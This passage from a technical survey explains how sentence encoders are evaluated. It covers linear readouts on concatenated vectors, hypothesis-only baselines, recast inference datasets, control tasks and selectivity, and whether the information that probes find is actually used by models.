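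The left side should be positive and the right side negative, but they are equal, so at least one of the four answers must be wrong. Three can be right, for example when the texts contribute 2 and 0, the hypotheses contribute −1 and 1, and c is zero.

| | The mouse ran after the cat (−1) | The cat ran after the mouse (+1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mouse chased the cat (2) | 1, right | 3, wrong |
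| The cat chased the mouse (0) | −1, right | 1, right |

A linear classifier on concatenated vectors cannot score above 75% on a test made entirely of such sets of four, even if the encoder is perfect. This limit holds for any a and b and any vectors.

Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, found this problem with single words. They trained classifiers to tell from two words' vectors whether one word entails the other, as "cat" entails "animal". They then recombined words from true pairs into false ones, such as "banana" and "animal". The classifiers accepted false pairs at about 0.94 times the rate at which they accepted true ones. They had mostly learned that "animal" is the kind of word that other words entail, regardless of the word it was paired with. Levy and colleagues traced the failure to the lack of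 a term that multiplies the two vectors together. Methods that include such a term reduced the ratio to about 0.62 but improved overall performance only slightly, so even when a readout can compare two vectors, the vectors may contain little information that makes the comparison useful.

The limit applies only in crossed designs, where the same hypotheses occur with different texts and the right label changes with the text. Most inference datasets are not crossed. In *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching*, Mou, Men and colleagues (2015) trained an encoder on SNLI, concatenating the two sentence vectors and feeding them to a linear output layer. It reached 79.3% accuracy on three labels, although each label's score was the sum of a text part and a hypothesis part. SNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis for one particular caption, so a classifier seldom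 has to compare the two.

### Difference and product

Subtracting one vector from the other doesn't let a linear classifier compute anything new, because a weighted sum of the entries of v − u is w · v − w · u, which is the formula above with a = w and b = −w. Mou and colleagues pointed this out themselves.

Suppose that an encoder stores who did the chasing in a single entry, as +r for the mouse and −r for the cat. If the two sentences agree, the difference between their entries is 0. If they disagree, it is 2r or −2r, depending on which sentence has the mouse as the chaser. Because 0 lies between −2r and 2r, no single threshold can separate "same" from "opposite".

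Either the absolute difference or the product of the two entries solves the problem. The absolute difference, |v − u|, is 0 for "same" and 2r for both kinds of "opposite", so a threshold at r separates them. The product is r² for "same" and −r² for "opposite", so a threshold at 0 separates them. A hidden layer can also compute the absolute difference from u and v. One unit outputs v − u when that is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same for u − v, and their sum is |v − u|.

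InferSent, the encoder of Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, gives its classifier the two sentence vectors, their absolute difference and their entry-by-entry product, four times as many numbers as one vector has. Tests of the finished encoder on sentence-pair tasks, such as SICK's inference questions and paraphrase detection, use the same features.

In Mou and colleagues' experiment, adding the product raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.7%. Adding the plain difference raised it to 81.6%, even though a linear layer can already compute the difference from the two vectors. They concluded that the extra feature helps training find a better solution. Such features can therefore help either by letting the classifier compute something new or by improving training, so a higher score does not show that the classifier needed to compare the vectors.

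When the encoder and readout are trained together, the readout also shapes the vectors. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) describes a BERT encoder trained on inference pairs with a linear classifier, which was then discarded so that sentences could be compared by cosine. The cosines correlated with human similarity ratings at 0.66 when the classifier's input was only the two vectors, and at 0.81 when it also included their absolute difference. *Advancing Semantic Textual Similarity Modeling* (2024) reports a larger gain for a BERT encoder trained with a different method, from 0.53 to 0.76 on average over seven test sets. A classifier on concatenated vectors can do well without the vectors of matching sentences becoming similar, but including the absolute difference encourages that similarity.

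A newer method also concatenates the two vectors, but it classifies the pair by the length of a transformed vector. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, look for a matrix M that maps the joined vector to zero if the pair has a given relation, and to a vector of length at least 1 if it does not. In the chasing example, such a matrix could compute v − u. The length would then be 0 for "same" and 2r for both kinds of "opposite", because length, like the absolute difference, does not depend on sign.

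They tested 40 relations between words. In all three models, they found matrices with no error for grammatical relations, such as a word and its inflected form, but not for relations of meaning, such as part and whole. Part of this contrast follows from the arithmetic of concatenation and would appear with almost any vectors. For example, Canada goes with English and with French, and France goes with French. If M maps these three pairs to zero, it must also map the wrong pair, France and English, to zero, by the same sum as before. This problem arises only in relations where a word can have several partners. The perfect results are also easy to get, because many matrices fit when a relation has one or two hundred pairs and the joined vectors have at least 600 entries.

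### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity needs no training. Like the product features, it multiplies corresponding entries, so it can register a match between two sentences. But it adds the products with equal weight, so it can't single out one part of the meaning. Suppose two vectors of length 1 agree in every entry except the one for the chaser, which is +r in one vector and −r in the other. Their cosine is 1 − 2r². If r is 0.1, the cosine is 0.98, so the sentences look almost identical. A trained classifier could give that entry a large weight and ignore the rest.

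*Sentence-BERT* shows how much results can depend on the way an answer is read from a vector. Cosines between averages of BERT's token vectors, before any further training, had a correlation of 0.55 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.61 for averages of the older GloVe word vectors. But with a trained classifier on seven other tasks, mostly about opinion and sentiment, BERT scored higher, at 84.9% compared with 81.5% for GloVe. The paper attributes the reversal to cosine treating all dimensions equally, while a classifier can weight some more heavily than others. The tasks also differ, so the readout may not explain the whole reversal.

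Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so it cannot show that "A dog barked" entails "An animal barked" but not the reverse. It is a reasonable measure for paraphrase, where direction matters less, and for search, but only a rough hint for inference.

### What translation encoders held

Poliak and colleagues applied the side-by-side readout to SPR, FN+ and DPR, the recast datasets for proto-roles, paraphrase and pronouns. They trained four translation systems, from English into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and German, and froze the English encoders. Each encoder was a four-layer bidirectional LSTM. Its last states in the two directions, 500 numbers each, were joined into a sentence vector of 1,000 numbers. A linear classifier took the vectors for the text and the hypothesis together, 2,000 numbers in all.

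The table shows accuracy in per cent when the classifier was trained and tested on the same set. The last column is for the network of White and colleagues, whose encoders were trained on the inference pairs themselves.

| Set | Arabic | Spanish | Chinese | German | Majority baseline | Encoder trained on the set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPR (proto-roles) | 72.1 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 73.1 | 65 | 80.6 |
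| FN+ (paraphrase) | 56.2 | 56.1 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 57 | 80.5 |
| DPR (pronouns) | 49.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50 | 49.5 |

Only the proto-role scores beat the baseline. Poliak and colleagues concluded that translation encoders might learn the most about proto-roles, do not focus on resolving pronouns, and may capture paraphrase poorly.

A linear classifier on concatenated vectors cannot compare them, but this limit does not explain the failures on paraphrase and pronouns. Poliak and colleagues tried two alternatives. A three-layer classifier gave slightly better results with similar trends. The second readout took the largest value at each position across all the states, formed InferSent's features, and fed them to a classifier with a hidden layer. It scored 72.4% to 73.7% on SPR, 57.8% to 58.3% on FN+ against a more exact baseline of 57.5%, and 49.8% to 50.1% on DPR. On MultiNLI, a general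 inference set with several genres of text, it scored 40% to 45%, below the linear classifier's 46% to 49%.

How the vectors were formed may explain more. These translation systems used attention, which lets the second half of the system use the encoder's state at every word. The encoder therefore does not have to pack the whole sentence into its last states, as Skip-Thought's did. Taking the maximum over all states partly addresses this problem, but it also condenses the sentence in a way the encoder was not trained for.

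**Proto-roles.** The successful scores are weaker than they look, because none of the four reaches the 74.7% that recognising the template alone would achieve. But the encoders beat always guessing the most common label on six of the sixteen properties, shown here with accuracies averaged over the four encoders.

| Property of the participant | Accuracy | Most common label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was aware of being involved | 76.6 | 60.9 |
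| Chose to be involved | 74.9 | 64.5 |
| Caused the event | 72.1 | 63.4 |
| Existed as a physical object | 72.4 | 65.9 |
| Was sentient | 80.7 | 75.5 |
| Existed before the event | 68.5 | 64.8 |

All four encoders beat the baseline on six of the sixteen properties, most of them typical of agents, and none beat it on the other ten. The worst result was 34.7%, against a baseline of 55.2%, for the property of being of use in the event. Always giving the same answer would have scored higher, whichever of the two answers it was.

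One possible explanation for both the successes and that failure, which Poliak and colleagues do not discuss, is that the classifier learned that hypotheses about agent-like participants are usually entailed. This would help with awareness and choice but hurt with properties that typically belong to the things agents act on or use, because a linear score cannot easily count the same trait in favour of one property and against another. For the classifier to do that, the encoder would have to combine participant and property in the hypothesis vector.

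Poliak and colleagues doubted whether the encoders capture proto-roles at all. In English, the agent is usually the grammatical subject and the patient usually the object, and earlier work suggested that LSTMs can learn grammar from some kinds of training. An encoder could therefore do well on the same six properties by marking the subject, without representing who acted on purpose. Distinguishing such an encoder from one that captures proto-roles requires sentences in which the subject is not the agent, such as passives.

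**Paraphrase.** On FN+, the classifiers did slightly worse than the constant answer. Those trained on SPR scored 56.1% to 57.0% on FN+, a little higher than those trained on FN+ itself. FN+ sentences are long, averaging 31 words, but length does not seem to explain the poor results, because the classifiers did not do noticeably better on short sentences.

Many of FN+'s faulty swaps change a word's part of speech, so Poliak and colleagues split the development set by whether the new word had the same part of speech as the old one. The three encoders trained on United Nations documents did better where the part of speech had changed. The Spanish one, for example, scored 59.1% there and 52.6% elsewhere. This suggests that their vectors reflected broken grammar more than a change of meaning. The German encoder did worse where the part of speech had changed, scoring 46.0% there and 50.2% elsewhere.

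**Pronouns.** Each DPR hypothesis repeats its own text with a name in place of the pronoun, so the design is not crossed and a linear classifier could in principle get every pair right. But a text adds the same amount, a · v, to the scores of both its hypotheses, so only the hypothesis vectors can make those scores differ. The classifier would have to rate "the bee wanted pollen" as more plausible than "the flower wanted pollen" without using the text. The linear result therefore can't show whether the text's vector contains the pronoun's referent. The richer readout could have used that information, but it also stayed at 50%. It may have needed more than the roughly 2,000 training pairs to learn how.

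The scores are also too close to 50% to come from guessing. On roughly a thousand test pairs, guesses would typically miss 50% by about 1.6 points, but all twelve DPR results, across the three training sets, lie between 49.8% and 50.4%. The linear classifiers probably gave both hypotheses of nearly every text the same label, which is right exactly half the time. That would happen if changing one name in a sentence barely moved its vector in the direction the classifier uses.

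**Target language.** With the simple readout, the Spanish encoder had the highest SPR score and was best on five of the six properties in the table above. Its lead was larger when the classifier was trained on DPR and tested on SPR. It scored 57.1% and the others scored 43.9% to 47.0%, but all four scores were below the baseline. With InferSent's features, the German encoder was slightly ahead on all three sets, but it had trained on different documents from the other three, so its lead could come from the data instead of the language. Poliak and colleagues declined to generalise about particular languages. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, who used one source of parliamentary text throughout, found that the choice of French, German or Finnish as the target language made little difference on their ten tasks.

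## How to tell whether a score comes from the encoder

Probes on the four frozen translation encoders scored 72% to 74% on SPR, the proto-role set, where the majority baseline is 65%. The margin is evidence about the encoders only if nothing else could have produced it. But the wording of the test items can reveal the labels, and a probe can learn a task from its own training examples. Even if a vector holds the information, the model that produced it may not use it.

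### Answering without the text

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested whether the wording of a hypothesis gives away its label. They gave InferSent's network only the hypothesis, without the text it is normally paired with. The accuracy of such a network is the hypothesis-only baseline. Nobody can know whether "A woman is sleeping" follows from a photo caption without seeing the caption, so if the network clearly beats the majority baseline, the hypotheses must contain cues to their labels.

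The network was trained and tested separately on ten datasets. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Its last column gives the best published result at the time for a system with access to both sentences. The first two Multi-NLI figures are for development data.

| Set | Where the hypotheses come from | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline | Best with both sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
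| SPR | recast | 86.6 | 65.4 | 80.6 |
| FN+ | recast | 61.1 | 57.5 | 80.5 |
| DPR | recast | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| SNLI | crowd workers | 69.0 | 34.3 | 89.3 |
| Multi-NLI | crowd workers | 55.5 | 35.5 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | science exam questions | 66.6 | 60.0 | 77.3 |
| JOCI | generated by a program | 62.6 | 57.3 | – |
| Add-one | one adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| SICK | sentences rewritten by rule | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
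| MPE | simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |

The network beat the majority baseline on six of the ten sets, and on SNLI it doubled it. To find the cues, Poliak and colleagues computed for each word w and label l the share of hypotheses containing w that have that label:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

Among the SNLI hypotheses counted, 88% of those containing "sleeping" are contradictions, as are all 52 containing "Nobody". SNLI's captions describe photos of people doing things, so an easy way to contradict one is to say that the person is asleep or that nobody is there.

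The four sets without any gain all have about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so the network may have had too few examples to learn the cues. In DPR, the pronoun set, a high score would not be a sign of a flaw, because a model could judge a hypothesis without its text by using the knowledge that the set is meant to test. For example, the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient" repeats everything in its text except the pronoun, so a model that has enough knowledge about dogs could judge it correctly from the hypothesis alone.

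### What the baseline means for SPR and FN+

On SPR the hypothesis-only network scored 86.6%, far above the translation encoders and also above the 80.6% scored by White and colleagues' network, which saw both sentences. Recognising the template gets a classifier to about 75%, so the rest must come from the words for the participant. The network correctly judged that experts were sentient and "the campaign" was not, but it failed on expressions such as "Some" or "Each side", which do not reveal what kind of thing they refer to. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this bias from a quirk of wording, because experts really are sentient. But a model can still answer most SPR items without working out what happened in the text.

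The results for individual properties cast more doubt on the translation encoders. They beat the majority baseline on six properties, including awareness, choice and sentience. Those six are among the seven on which the hypothesis-only network gained most, and its development-set accuracy on each was 10 to 16 points higher than their test-set accuracy. Their apparent knowledge of proto-roles may therefore have been little more than knowledge of which words refer to people. The comparison is not quite fair, since the hypothesis-only network trained its own encoder on SPR, while the translation encoders stayed frozen. A closer check would keep a translation encoder frozen and give the classifier only the hypothesis vector.

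On FN+, the paraphrase set, the hypothesis-only network scored 61.1%. The best result for a translation encoder, with the richer readout, was 58.3%. FN+ has few words that strongly favour one label, so Poliak and colleagues looked at grammar instead. Faulty swaps such as "That is the way the system creations" tend to end up as "not entailed", so bad grammar can predict the label. They checked 200 hypotheses by hand, 50 for each combination of correct label and network's answer, and counted how many were grammatical:

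| Correct label | Network answered "entailed" | Network answered "not entailed" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailed | 88% | 68% |
| Not entailed | 38% | 20% |

Grammatical hypotheses are much more common in the top row, so grammaticality is correlated with the label. Within each row, they are also more common where the network predicted "entailed", which suggests that it had learned this correlation.

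Weighted by how often each combination occurs, these counts imply that about 77% of the entailed hypotheses and about 24% of the non-entailed ones are grammatical. A program that judged only grammaticality would therefore score about 76% on FN+, close to the 80.5% of White and colleagues' network. By this rough estimate, fewer than half of all FN+ hypotheses are grammatical, but White and colleagues' annotator accepted 77 of 100, so the two groups must have applied different standards.

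A hypothesis-only network cannot find cues that involve both sentences, such as how many words they share, so test builders have to remove those cues when they construct the items.

### Thirteen more recast datasets

In *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation*, Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018) used the hypothesis-only score as the standard for a much larger recast collection, the Diverse Natural Language Inference Collection (DNC). The DNC has 570,459 pairs from 13 datasets, which cover seven phenomena.

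| Phenomenon | Datasets | Pairs | What the hypothesis states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named entities | 2 | 321,376 | that a name in the text is, say, a location |
| Verbs and their constructions | 3 | 152,221 | what follows from a verb used in a certain way |
| Event factuality | 3 | 47,720 | that an event happened, or that it did not |
| Relations | 1 | 25,132 | for example, that a person was born in a place |
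| Puns | 2 | 17,546 | that someone heard a pun, or did not |
| Sentiment | 1 | 6,000 | that a reviewer liked something, or did not |
| Gendered pronouns | 1 | 464 | whom a pronoun refers to |

Most of the conversions use templates. For event factuality, each annotated event gives two hypotheses. The text "I'll need to ponder" entails "The pondering did not happen" but not "The pondering happened". Puns and reviews need a frame around the original sentence, because a pun on its own does not state anything about puns. For example, the text becomes "Kim heard masks have no face value" and the hypothesis is "Kim heard a pun". For named entities, a program fills in either the right type or a wrong type that the same name has elsewhere in the data.

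The three verb sets test inferences that depend on both a word and its grammar. "Jo didn't remember that she ate" implies that Jo ate, but "Jo didn't remember to eat" implies that she did not. The first set, MegaVeridicality, removes other content from such sentences. Ten people read sentences such as "Someone knew that a particular thing happened" and judged whether the thing happened. Their majority answer determines which of three hypotheses is entailed. The second set turns entries in VerbNet, a dictionary of verb classes, into pairs such as "Michael swatted the fly" and "Michael caused the swatting". The third, VerbCorner, uses crowd judgements about movement, contact, force and other simple properties.

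Two parts needed more manual work. For the pronoun set, people wrote the hypotheses. This set uses Winogender schemas, which are sentences that come in versions differing only in the pronoun's gender. It can therefore also show whether a system resolves "he" and "she" differently. For relations, a program took facts such as a person's birthplace from a database and looked for sentences that mention both the person and the place. Many of these sentences, such as "Stefan had visited his son in Bulgaria", don't state a birthplace, so people judged each pair.

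Poliak and colleagues trained InferSent's network from scratch on each set, once with both sentences and once with the hypothesis alone. The last column of the table gives results for a network they trained only on Multi-NLI and tested on the DNC. The pronoun set was too small to train on.

| Set | Majority | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | Gain from the text | Trained on Multi-NLI only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
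| Event factuality | 50.0 | 69.1 | 83.1 | +13.9 | 54.9 |
| VerbCorner | 50.0 | 76.8 | 88.6 | +11.8 | 45.3 |
| MegaVeridicality | 66.7 | 77.8 | 86.0 | +8.1 | 55.9 |
| Named entities | 50.0 | 91.5 | 92.5 | +1.0 | 53.0 |
| Puns | 50.0 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| Sentiment | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 56.5 |
| VerbNet | 53.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 45.7 |
| Relations | 59.5 | 64.8 | 61.9 | −2.9 | 66.8 |
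| Gendered pronouns | 50.0 | – | – | – | 50.7 |

The network's largest gain over the majority baseline is 42 points, on named entities, and almost all of it comes from memorizing the training data. "Hong Kong" occurs there 130 times and is a location every time, so the network can classify "Hong Kong is a location" as true without using the text. Its score on event factuality is lower but is much better evidence that it had learned to draw an inference from the text.

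The gains of exactly zero are mostly due to a lack of training data. On puns, both versions scored 60.36%, probably because each had learned only that "heard a pun" is true more often than not. But when Poliak and colleagues trained the network on the whole DNC and then on the pun set, it reached 93.2% with both sentences and 60.0% with the hypothesis alone. The same procedure raised the sentiment score to 81.0%.

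The network trained on Multi-NLI scored 70.2% on that set's own test but fell below the majority baseline on all three verb sets. On named entities, event factuality and puns, it scored lower than a hypothesis-only network trained on the set being tested. On event factuality, it scored 54.9%, while a network trained only on Multi-NLI's hypotheses scored 66.3%. A likely reason is that crowd workers often write contradictions with a negation, so a network trained on their hypotheses can learn to reject negated ones. This works well on event factuality because most of the events in the recast sentences did happen, so "did not happen" is usually wrong.

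A network trained on Multi-NLI could score low on the DNC because the format is unfamiliar, since hypotheses such as "Kim heard a pun" look nothing like what crowd workers write. The low scores therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one Poliak and colleagues drew, which was that Multi-NLI does not test the phenomena in the DNC, although its makers had said that it covers nearly the full complexity of the language. Training the Multi-NLI network further on the pun set gave 92.5%, almost as good as starting from a network trained on the DNC, so it had learned something useful for puns that the direct test did not show.

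### Cues in newer inference data

The problem became worse when researchers began replacing crowd workers with language models. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers and asked them to write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. When they trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, it scored 72% on SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the three machine-written sets.

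The models repeat themselves far more than people do. GPT-4 used "swimming" 16,281 times in 133,629 training hypotheses, and 92% of the hypotheses containing the word are contradictions, evidently because "swimming in a pool" contradicts almost any photo. Simple classifiers given only ten chosen words scored above 60% on each machine-written set, while on SNLI ten words barely helped. Correct labels don't prevent this. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample and with 92.7% of SNLI's. The models date from 2023 and the researchers did not filter their output, so the figures show a risk of the method but don't measure what a current model would write.

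Dataset builders now often report a hypothesis-only check, but its value depends on how they run it. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference set about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models with 27 billion parameters got F1 scores of 21% to 29% from the hypotheses alone, where chance is 33.3%, and concludes that the set is robust against simple artifacts. But scores below chance suggest that the models had not been trained on the set's hypotheses, and without that training a model can't learn which words go with which label. Whether or not the data contain cues, a model that answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing would also get a low F1, because the score averages over the labels.

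The text can also contain cues. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) examines fact-checking data, where a system must decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. Earlier work had shown that classifiers do well on one such dataset when given only the claim. This paper studies what a model can learn from how dataset builders put together the "not enough" evidence.

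### When the probe does the learning

Even with clean test items, a high score may come from the probe, because the probe is itself a trained model. With enough examples, a powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the encoder did not compute, as long as the vectors preserve the words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives probes a task with no linguistic content to measure how much they can learn by themselves.

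Their main example is tagging each word with its part of speech. They used word vectors from ELMo, a recurrent language model of 2018 that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. The real task has 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew one of the 45 at random for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it occurs. No encoder can have learned these tags in advance. A probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering its tag from training. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

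selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large non-linear probe score about equally well on the real task. But the large one can also memorise arbitrary tags for nearly every word, so its 97.3% score is little evidence of what ELMo had encoded. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely lowered its score on the real task and made memorising harder. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such probes, did not reliably help.

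Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between representations. With a linear probe for parts of speech, ELMo's first layer scored 97.2%, its second layer 96.6%, and an untrained network on top of the same word vectors 96.3%. But the second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify each word more easily from the first layer, and that it uses the word's identity to guess the part of speech.

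### Objections to control tasks

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found that the control score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. A linear probe got 48.8% of the random tags right with vectors from GPT-2, and 35.8% with vectors from a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. For a probe with a hidden layer, the figures were 69.6% and 45.7%. Pre-training had apparently made words easier to identify. A high control score can therefore reflect a good representation of words, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the probe or the model is at fault.

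Their own method uses no separate probe. It learns a sequence of vectors, a kind of prompt, to put in front of the input, and GPT-2 itself then gives the answer. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the copy with random weights, it got only 13.1% of the real parts of speech right, about the same as always giving the most common tag, while the linear probe still reached 38.8%. By that test, it learned the least by itself, so the two checks can rank the same probes in opposite orders.

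Belinkov points out in his review that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. The word "dog" occurs in both the training and the test data, so a probe can memorise its tag in training and reuse it at test, but a sentence almost never recurs. If every sentence gets its own random label, the control score on new sentences stays at chance however powerful the probe is, so subtracting it doesn't show how much of the real score comes from the probe. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) reports a similar case in another field. Its control labels are random for each token, and across one layer its probes' selectivity rose by 26.70 points while their plain accuracy rose by 26.71, so subtracting the control score barely changed the measured gain.

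Selectivity can also understate what a model encodes when the real task depends on context. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), probes for a word's depth in the grammatical tree had negative selectivity throughout the training of two language models. A word's depth changes from sentence to sentence, so it is harder to predict than a fixed random label. The negative values do not mean that the models held no information about depth, and selectivity rose during training.

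Some researchers therefore leave out the control and choose their data to prevent memorising. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that its probes of how many times a letter occurs in a word can do without the control, because no test word occurs in the training data and the probes are linear. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues similarly use different target words for training and testing in their tense and number tasks.

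A better general rule is to design the control around the shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will correct a wrong answer when researchers transplant it. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes at the layers under study scored higher than the shuffled control.

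Sometimes a finer baseline is enough to tell. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) uses probes to predict, from a model's internal state, which ingredients it will avoid in a recipe. The overall majority baseline is 65.0%, but always predicting the most common answer for each ingredient scores 77.4%. At one early layer, a linear and a non-linear probe both scored exactly 77.4%, which would have looked like a clear success against the 65.0% baseline alone. SPR has the same problem, because each template has its own most common label.

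### Measuring information and effort

Another response to the problem is to define what a probe should measure. Belinkov describes a proposal by Tiago Pimentel and others to treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, I(z; h), the number of bits by which knowing the vector h reduces uncertainty about the property z. To compare representations, they apply a control function c to the vector, which removes part of what it contains, and compute the gain:

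G = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

For example, if c reduces a word's vector in context to its plain word vector, G is the information that context adds. Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz later found this criterion and selectivity to be almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments.

Mutual information doesn't reflect how hard information is to extract. An encoder computes its vector from the sentence, so the vector can't contain more information about, say, who chased whom than the sentence does. But the encoder can make that information easier to extract. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring this with minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the vectors.

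In one version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in batches, and the sender and receiver both retrain the same probe on the labels sent so far. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, the probe learns it early and the remaining labels take few bits. With arbitrary labels, the number of bits per label stays high for longer, even if a large probe could eventually memorise them all. The total number of bits therefore reflects both how accurate the probe is and how many labels it needed to get there.

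The field has not settled on one of these measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, recommends control tasks, the simplest adequate probe, a comparison with random representations and, where the trade-off matters, description length.

### Information that nothing uses

Suppose a probe passes all these checks and the vector does contain the tense of the main verb. Researchers have often concluded from such a result that the model relies on tense for the task it learned. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues hoped that probing would help "to pinpoint the information a model is relying upon". *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested that inference by training encoders on a task for which the property was useless.

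They selected the Multi-NLI pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, 69,652 of them for training. Since tense is the same throughout this set, it can't help decide whether one sentence follows from the other. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large random samples of Multi-NLI, in which tense varies. They did the same for subject number and object number, using only singulars. Then they froze the encoders and probed them with Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues' tasks. The table shows probe accuracies for two of the encoders, with chance at 50%.

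| Encoder and property | Property varies in training | Property constant in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bag of words, tense | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| Bag of words, subject number | 76.6 | 75.7 |
| Bag of words, object number | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| Two-way LSTM (last state), tense | 80.4 | 78.4 |
| Two-way LSTM (last state), subject number | 81.5 | 78.9 |
| Two-way LSTM (last state), object number | 72.7 | 72.8 |

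Probe scores were similar whether or not the property could have helped the encoder with its task. Some of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the LSTM on Multi-NLI with random word vectors instead, its score on tense fell from 74.6% to 63.0% and its score on subject number from 71.8% to 67.5%. In the comparison with constant tense, random word vectors gave 62.9%, against 63.9% where tense varied. The researchers describe the properties as still encoded "to a large extent", which is generous for tense, at 13 points above chance. The control sets are also imperfect, because the automatic parser that sorted the sentences agreed with the original tense labels only 89% of the time. Even so, the main comparison shows that a probe score of 80% on tense is no evidence that the encoder needed tense for its task.

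Ravichander and colleagues got cleaner evidence from an artificial task. The "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b, and one string entailed another if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at random into half of the strings, never in first position. An LSTM encoder learned the task perfectly, and a probe could tell from its vectors with 90.3% accuracy whether a string contained a c, although the c never affected the answer. They also tried to train the encoder to hide the c by rewarding it when a second classifier failed to detect the letter. The second classifier did fail, but a new probe still found the c at least 94% of the time. Smaller vectors retained less of this information, so encoders may keep it partly because they have room for it.

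To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change the information and see what happens. In amnesic probing, they remove the direction w that a linear probe has found from the vector h:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

They then let the model continue with h′ and measure how much worse it does. But removing one direction can leave the information in place, as the toy vectors for the dog and the cat show. The probe with weights (−1, 1) separated (4.19, 5.38), where the dog chases, from (5.94, 2.75), where the cat does. Removing its direction turns the vectors into (4.785, 4.785) and (4.345, 4.345). The old probe now gives both a score of 0, but a new one could still separate them by checking whether the first number is above 4.5. Removing that direction as well would leave (0, 0) in both cases, erasing everything else the vectors contained. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes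 the point about removing one direction in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

Experiments have given mixed evidence on whether models use the information that probes detect. According to Belinkov, one group adjusted a language model's internal states in the direction given by a probe for singular and plural. The model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it evidently used that information. Yanai Elazar and others used repeated projection to remove information about parts of speech and grammatical relations from a language model, and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not always hurt performance much. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance doesn't prove the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

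A probe on a recent language model can find more information than the model's answers show, or less. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) reports that a probe on a model's internal vectors found information about which words a speaker stresses, beyond what the words themselves reveal. But when asked to pick out the stressed words, commercial models reached at most 60.5% accuracy on a three-way task, below the 62.0% from giving each word its most common label. In the recipe study, by contrast, models asked directly what they would leave out were right 87.8% of the time, more often than any probe.

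For sentence encoders, the user of the information is often the system that receives the vector rather than the encoder itself. A search engine that ranks texts by cosine may barely use information that a trained classifier could extract from the same vectors.

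## Testing composition with controlled sentences

Hypothesis-only baselines and control tasks find shortcuts in existing datasets. To test composition, several groups have instead written their own sentences, designed so that a model with information about each word, but not about how the words combine, can do no better than chance. They usually do this by giving different labels to sentences that contain the same words. For example, "the professor recommended the student" and "the student recommended the professor" have the same average word vector and differ only in who recommended whom.

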